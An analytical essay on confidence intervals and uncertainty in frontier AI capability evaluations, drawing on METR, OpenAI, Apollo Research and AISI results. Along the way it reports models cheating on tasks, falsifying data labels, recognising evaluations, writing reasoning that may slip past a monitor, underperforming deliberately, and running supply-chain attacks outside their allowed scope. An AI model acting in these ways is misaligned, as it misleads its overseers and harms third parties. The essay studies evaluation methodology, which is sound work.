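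Contamination usually raises scores, and its effect is hard to distinguish from real ability. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left them out, most models' 50% time horizons changed by 5–10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the machine-learning tasks. Those tasks require the kind of optimisation at which Opus 4.6 is unusually strong, so the drop may only show how much a handful of tasks can move an estimate.

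### An interval with its omissions listed

These figures on public tasks come from a March 2026 note in which METR (2026) examined what its own intervals leave out. METR's suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families. It models the success rate on a task that takes a human t hours as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. To compute an interval, METR redraws families of tasks at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. The resulting interval includes the first three sources in the table of eight. According to the note, other choices could also have moved the estimate:

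| Source | Effect on recent 50% time horizons | In METR's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives | No |
| Noise in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% | No |

Human task times are noisy because few people have attempted each task. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length. If nobody had been timed completing a task, a researcher guessed its length, and 80% of these guesses fall within a factor of 4. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Running the model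 more times would not correct this, but timing more people would.

The shape of the curve matters because one curve has to fit both very easy and very hard tasks. If METR changes Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeds on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon falls from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results are strictly better. A few failures on easy tasks had forced the fitted curve to be shallow. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and drops to 50% at a shorter task length.

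*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. METR found that reasonable alternative choices generally produce estimates inside such intervals, but the omitted errors mostly shift the estimate in the same direction, so they do not cancel out. Correcting for noise in the task times and leaving out public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 5 hours 20 minutes, close to the lower limit. Adding tasks narrows the interval but does not remove errors in the human times and the curve. For Opus 4.5, a larger suite cut the upper limit from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

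### At the edge of the task set

To put an upper limit on a model's ability, an evaluator needs tasks that the model can't do. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The phrase "at least" reflects the limits of the task suite. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. The phrase doesn't set a firm minimum, because the interval extends well below 16 hours.

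None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit of 55 hours depends on the assumed curve continuing beyond the data. The same is true of two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. A horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times as long as any task the model attempted.

Longer tasks would reduce the error that comes from extrapolating a curve. METR added some in November 2026, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one new task, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged whether these were useful. Such tasks are closer to real research than those a program can mark, but they bring more grader error, since two researchers may disagree about what is useful.

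### Incredible certitude

The economist Charles Manski has long criticised analysts who report precise results that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe. He argues that stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which predicts how proposed laws will affect US government finances. In 2010 the office predicted that a major health-care bill would reduce deficits by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the effect depended on how millions of people and firms would respond.

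He recommends starting with the weakest assumptions that are easy to defend, reporting the range of answers they allow, and then showing how each further assumption narrows it. The width of these ranges doesn't come from sampling, so it would remain even with unlimited data.

This approach suits cheating well, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Suppose a model succeeds honestly in 40 of 100 runs, fails in 45 and cheats in 15. If we assume nothing about those 15, its success rate in this batch without cheating could be anything from 40% to 55%. If we assume it would have solved them no more often than the other 85, of which it solved 47%, the range narrows to between 40% and 47%. If we assume it would have solved them exactly as often, the range becomes a single value of 47%.

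An evaluator makes the last assumption by discarding the cheating runs and treating the score on the rest as the model's success rate. That assumption may well be false. The 47% would be too high if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, and could be too low if it cheats on tasks it could have solved because cheating is quicker.

Sampling error widens the original range of 40% to 55%. The lower Wilson limit for 40 successes and the upper limit for 55 give a range of 31% to 64% for the long-run rate. If the shares stayed the same, 10,000 runs would shrink this to between 39% and 56%, but no number of runs could make it narrower than the original range.

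METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol follow the same pattern, since the first counts every cheating attempt as a failure and the third counts every one as a success. They aren't strict bounds, though, because turning failures into successes can lower a fitted time horizon, as happened with Opus 4.6 and the short tasks, even though it can only raise a plain success rate. METR can also rescore only the cheating it detects, which is similar to the problem of missed incidents.

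### Bounds that are too wide to use

An interval that allows for every doubt may be too wide to be informative. A model could be hiding its ability in every run, so its true success rate could be as high as 100%. If the testers' software could also have recorded false successes, the true rate could be as low as 0%. An interval from 0% to 100% adds nothing to what was known before the evaluation, so a regulator would have to ignore such reports.

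Manski would reply that the widest range is only the starting point, and that readers can see how much each assumption narrows it and stop at the last one they accept. I think this is right, but evaluators still have to judge which doubts the widest range should include. It should allow for errors by a grader that has been caught making mistakes, but not for the bare possibility that the log files are false.

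Many of these errors also bias scores mainly in one direction. Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance make a model look less capable than it is, so its true capability may lie above the interval's upper limit, but they give no reason to doubt the lower limit. Contamination and unnoticed cheating make a model look more capable than it is, and evaluators can reduce both by reading transcripts and writing new tasks.

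Wide bounds can also be enough for a decision. A developer whose safeguards apply above a time horizon of 4 hours would reach the same verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol under all three scoring rules, because the lowest interval starts at 5 hours. With a threshold of 50 hours, the verdict would depend on the rule, since the first interval ends at 40 hours and the third estimate is over 270 hours. That developer should examine the cheating attempts instead of paying for more runs. Without settling on a time horizon, METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

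Another option is to publish a statistical interval together with a wider range based on judgment. In November 2026 METR estimated that, on a benchmark index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned the real figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR noted that the index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period might have been unusually slow.

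The wider range has no guaranteed coverage, because no repeatable procedure produced it, and readers have to trust METR's judgment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they can't check much of that judgment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

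## How do intervals change an evaluation report and what readers take from it?

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September 2026, gives 95% intervals for some results, such as how often the model refused harmful requests from adversarial prompts. The text gives none for the biology scores that OpenAI compares with its capability thresholds, but readers can work out rough ones because the card states how many questions each test contains.

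### Four biology tests

OpenAI uses four tests to judge whether a model has reached "High", the level at which it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Each test has an "indicative threshold" that reflects how well human experts did. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct and treats it as a cautious upper bound.

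| Test | Questions | Threshold | Plain score | Score with refusals as correct | 95% Wilson interval for that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 57.7% to 68.2% |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published lab protocols) | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 36.3% to 54.8% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 79.9% to 95.3% |
| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in unpublished protocols) | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 55.7% to 70.6% |

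These intervals treat the questions as a random sample of similar ones. They may be slightly too wide because OpenAI probably averaged several attempts at each question. With a single attempt per question, a score of 41.36% on ProtocolQA would mean 44.67 correct answers out of 108.

OpenAI compared the scores, not their intervals, with the thresholds. Astra scored above three of the four, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. The intervals clearly support the virology and TroubleshootingBench comparisons. TroubleshootingBench asks three questions about each of 52 protocols, and answers about the same protocol may be correlated. But even if the model always got all three right or all three wrong, the interval would only widen to between 50% and 75%. The other two comparisons are much closer. The upper end of the ProtocolQA interval is just above its threshold, and the lower end of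 the tacit-knowledge interval is just below its threshold.

How refusals are scored affects the tacit knowledge result more than chance does. If refusals count as wrong answers, the interval runs from 51% to 74%, entirely below the 80% threshold. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. METR had the same difficulty with runs in which a model cheated.

The thresholds are estimates too. The 54% on ProtocolQA is the 80th percentile among 19 scientists, and another 19 would have produced a different figure. If the scientists were a random sample, an interval with 96% coverage for the true 80th percentile would run from the eighth-best score to the best. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI tested only 12 experts, and in a random sample of that size there is a 7% chance that everyone would score below the true 80th percentile. A reader who compares a model's interval with a fixed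 threshold therefore leaves out part of the uncertainty.

None of this changes OpenAI's decision about Astra, because Astra scored clearly above the thresholds on two tests and OpenAI chose to be cautious. But it could matter for later models, because OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, on which models may have reached the highest level the tests can measure. That would leave one test on which Astra is clearly above the threshold and another on which it scored below the threshold but the interval includes it.

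Comparisons between successive cards also need intervals. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card for the later model GPT-6.2 Astra, the blogger thezvi wrote that the High-level biology tests "regressed slightly". If two models each score about 45% on a 108-question test and their results are unrelated, a gap of up to 13 points is within the usual 95% margin. The paired method would give a smaller margin, but it needs the results for each question.

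For "Critical", the next level up, OpenAI used tests of biological design. In one, the model predicts how well 1,100 variants of a virus's protein shell will package genetic material, and its score is the correlation between its ranking and the laboratory's. Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. If the variants are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.48 to 0.57, so the score is below the threshold by more than chance would explain. But OpenAI describes the threshold as preliminary. For the other three new tests, it says setting a threshold was difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Testing more variants would make the score more precise but wouldn't show whether 0.600 is the right threshold.

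### Results that come with counts

Elsewhere, the same card gives raw counts, so readers can compute intervals themselves. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. The Wilson intervals are 0.11% to 0.27% for Astra and 27% to 46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The bottom of GPT-5.6 Sol's interval is about a hundred times the top of Astra's, so 100 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol were more than enough for this comparison.

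Apollo still warned against reading much into Astra's low rate. Its testers had three days. Astra's written reasoning also showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. A narrow interval around the rate in this test is therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves when it treats its actions as real.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its own employees' past coding tasks with both models. Its automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as serious misbehaviour and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, which OpenAI reports as 53% fewer flags. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the drop is unlikely to be chance but its size is uncertain. Part of the drop may also be because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. It relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found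 in other tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information.

AISI's network simulations have much smaller counts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, and the count in the results it published in May was 3 of 10. The Wilson interval is 6% to 51% for 2 of 10 and 11% to 60% for 3 of 10, so readers should draw almost the same conclusion from either.

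The same article reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI's suite had 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty. Even if all 95 had been expert-level, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.6 points, assuming the two models' results are independent. A lead of 2.8 points is therefore no reason to believe that GPT-5.5 is better at such tasks in general.

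In December AISI published results from a harder simulation, "Zero Energy", which models a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted attack route. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The Clopper-Pearson interval is 74% to 100% for 12 of 12 and 72% to 100% for 11 of 11. Leaving out the unfinished run is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model, but counting it as a failure would change GPT-6 Astra's interval to 62% to 99.8%.

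A reader can therefore believe that both newer models usually succeed on Zero Energy, but not that they always do. The evidence covers only the setup tested, in which an error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended.

Outside dangerous-capability testing, statistical reporting is uncommon. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks and found that only about 16% used statistical methods to compare models. Most were academic papers, so the figure does not show how often developers' system cards report uncertainty.

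### The missing number behind 29.2%

In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether models would attack targets outside the scope of a security exercise. The test ran in a simulation, with the developer's filters against cyber misuse switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

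The article gives no numbers of runs, and the decimal places are no substitute for them. Many different counts round to the same two percentages. Here are three invented possibilities, with Wilson intervals and Fisher's exact test for the difference:

| Possible counts (Astra; GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95% interval for Astra | 95% interval for GPT-5.6 Sol | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 24; 1 of 16 | 15% to 49% | 1% to 28% | 0.11 |
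| 14 of 48; 3 of 48 | 18% to 43% | 2% to 17% | 0.006 |
| 140 of 480; 30 of 480 | 25% to 33% | 4% to 9% | below 0.001 |

With the smallest counts, the results would not establish that Astra attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. With 48 runs each, they would establish a difference but leave its size very uncertain. A reader could believe that Astra's rate is near 30% only if there were hundreds of runs. In its one-line summary, AISI claims only that Astra conducts such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models, which takes far fewer runs to establish than a precise rate.

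Readers also need to know how many runs are behind the zero for GPT-5.5. If AISI ran each model 48 times, chance alone would often produce a gap as large as 0 versus 3 successes (p = 0.24), so the data would not show that GPT-5.5 behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's card for Astra includes counts from an AISI evaluation of supply-chain attacks. Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (interval 9.5% to 15.2%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.1% to 1.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The intervals do not overlap, so the wording of the instructions made a real difference.

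Neither figure is close to 29.2%. If the 29.2% came from at least 48 runs, its interval would lie entirely above the one for 60 of 499, so chance would be a poor explanation for the gap. AISI may have used different instructions, a different version of the model or a different rule for what counts as an attack, but only a description of each test could show what caused the difference. A reader who saw only "29.2%" and "12%" could easily take them for conflicting measurements of the same rate.

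### One result written three ways

Astra's ProtocolQA score is a useful example because it is close to its threshold. A report could present the result like this:

> GPT-6 Astra scored 45% on ProtocolQA, below the expert threshold of 54%.

This version supports the belief that the model scored 45% on these questions. Most readers will also conclude that the model is worse than leading experts at finding errors in lab protocols. The score alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because a model whose long-run score on such questions was 54% would score 45% or lower about 4% or 5% of the time. That may be often enough to worry a cautious regulator, who can't calculate how often it would happen without knowing the number of questions.

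A second version adds the interval and the assumptions behind it:

> GPT-6 Astra scored 45% on the 108 questions in ProtocolQA, counting refusals as correct answers. If these questions are a fair sample of similar ones, the 95% interval for its score on such questions is 36% to 55% (Wilson's method).

A reader with no contrary background knowledge can now believe that the model would score between 36% and 55% on similar questions. They can conclude that the model is below a threshold of 60% and above a threshold of 30%, but the result is inconclusive for a threshold of 54%. The paragraph includes no guidance for a developer in that case.

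A third version includes a rule for such cases:

> We treat a model as having reached expert level on this test unless the whole 95% interval for its score is below 54%. GPT-6 Astra's interval is 36% to 55%. We have not shown that it is below expert level, so we treat it as having reached that level.

The verdict has changed from "below the threshold" to "treated as above it", although the data are the same. Because the test has not ruled out that the model has reached expert level, readers of this version are asked to assume that it has when deciding on safeguards, but not to believe it.

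One fewer correct answer would have reversed the new verdict. A score of 45% on 108 questions corresponds to 49 correct answers, and with 48 the whole interval would have been below 54%. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which is less strict than a 95% interval, would also have cleared the model. Any rule has borderline cases, so the developer should choose the rule before seeing the result. Otherwise it could pick whichever error rate gives the verdict it prefers.

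Critics of intervals worry that wide ones give developers an excuse to do nothing. A developer could cite the second version and say that the test has not shown its model to be above the threshold. The third version prevents this by presuming the model is dangerous until the test shows otherwise, which gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test. With 108 questions, the model has to score about nine points below the threshold for its whole interval to fall below the threshold. With 400 questions, five points would be enough.

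The safety and security chapter of the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for valid and reproducible evaluations, and for developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The nine points on ProtocolQA could form part of that margin, but they cover only sampling error. A developer would have to add more for weak elicitation and for doubts about the expert baseline.

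### What readers make of intervals

Institutes may hesitate to publish intervals because they fear losing readers' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, had 5,780 participants in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement in words that it was uncertain.

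Participants noticed the uncertainty, but it only slightly reduced their trust in the numbers and the source, and most of that reduction came from the verbal statements. If the same holds for capability reports, an institute loses little trust by printing "36% to 55%" and may lose more by writing that a score "is subject to some uncertainty". However, the participants were members of the public reading about familiar topics, not regulators or evaluation specialists. The experiments also measured trust, and a reader can trust an interval while misunderstanding it, as the survey of Dutch researchers showed.

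Readers sometimes confuse uncertainty about an average with variation between individual cases. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman (2020) studied this confusion in *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects in Scientific Results*. In their first experiment, participants saw charts of how well a treatment worked. Some charts had 95% confidence intervals, which are based on the standard error and show how precisely the researchers know the average. Others had 95% prediction intervals, which are based on the standard deviation and show where most individual outcomes would fall.

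Participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated the treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it than those who saw the wider prediction intervals. In a second experiment, people who saw only the uncertainty about the average underestimated how much individual outcomes vary. These participants were not evaluation specialists either, and they saw charts of a treatment effect, not tables of model scores.

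The same confusion could affect a trial of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. Suppose 500 people work with the model and average 55 points on a skills test, while 500 others work without it and average 50, with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. The confidence intervals are about 53 to 57 and 48 to 52. Because they don't overlap, a chart of them could lead readers to think that almost everyone with the model does better than those without it. But if the scores follow a bell curve, someone picked at random from the first group beats someone picked from the second only 57% of the time. The prediction intervals, roughly 16 to 94 and 11 to 89, show how much the two groups' scores overlap.

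Which interval to print depends on what the reader wants to predict. A regulator who asks whether the model raises average skill needs a confidence interval, preferably for the difference between the groups. A security team that expects ten intrusion attempts needs a range for how many might succeed. After 3 successes in 10 runs, a reader who initially considered every success rate equally likely should assign a probability of about 98% to between 0 and 7 successes in the next ten runs. This range is wider than the interval for the long-run rate because it also accounts for chance variation in those ten runs.

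### The price of a narrower interval

Evaluators often object that long runs are too expensive to repeat many times. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *Optimal stopping* also notes that evaluations are getting longer while developers leave less time for them between releases.

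This is an argument against doing many runs, but printing an interval for the runs already done costs nothing. The argument is also weaker than it sounds for Zero Energy. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 36 out of 36 runs, its lower limit would rise from 74% to 90%. At the median price, the 24 extra runs would cost about $4,000, and the 25 that GPT-6 Astra would need would cost about $10,700. Staff time to check the transcripts might add more than that, but these are small sums for a government deciding how to respond to such a model. A better objection is that AISI might learn more by spending the money on a second network.

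Evaluators can also stop repeating tasks whose results are already clear. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch describes optstop, a tool AISI has released for this purpose. It fits a hierarchical model as results come in, keeps sampling where uncertainty is high, and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Pilditch reports that in a test with 200 items and ten planned attempts at each, the tool removed between 57% and 97% of the attempts across nine settings and reached equivalent overall conclusions.

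Removing 97% of 2,000 attempts would leave 60, fewer than one for every three items. That may be enough to estimate an average, but it could miss a dangerous skill that appears on only a few items. The tool is designed to cut attempts more cautiously for weak models, where rare successes matter most. An evaluator concerned mainly with rare successes should still expect to remove much less than 97% of attempts.

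*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, also recommends sequential testing. It points out that ranking models, choosing between them and checking progress during training all need different amounts of data, so a benchmark of fixed size is larger than necessary for some purposes and too small to be reliable for others. When testing against a capability threshold, a model far from the threshold would need few runs, and most runs would go to models close to it.

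### When the verdict rests on more than a score

Developers can fairly reply that they rarely use one score to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company relied on expert assessments as well as its own evaluations when it announced in August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI later concluded from several demonstrations together that Astra had reached that level. In one, according to OpenAI, the model built an attack that began when a browser opened a web page, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In another, it combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account.

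An interval would add little to these findings. A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and the definition includes no success rate. A single working attack proves that the model can carry out that attack, and experts then have to judge whether there are enough different attacks to count as "many".

Some perfect scores that look like success rates are also demonstrations of this kind. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in browser software. It had five attempts at each flaw and needed only one complete success for full marks. A model that succeeded on half its attempts at every flaw would still earn full marks on about 97% of the flaws. The score is evidence that someone who can try several times will usually succeed, but it doesn't measure how often a single attempt works.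 OpenAI also warns that Astra may have seen some of these flaws in its training data.

Intervals matter more when a developer concludes that a model has not reached a level, because no single demonstration can prove that a capability is absent. OpenAI's finding that Astra is below Critical in biology depends on scores that fell short of their thresholds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a similar negative result from outside cyber tests, in which neither of the two models compared solved any challenge at the hardest level, "Elite". If that level had five independent challenges and a model attempted each once, failing all five would rule out only success rates above 45%, at 95% confidence.
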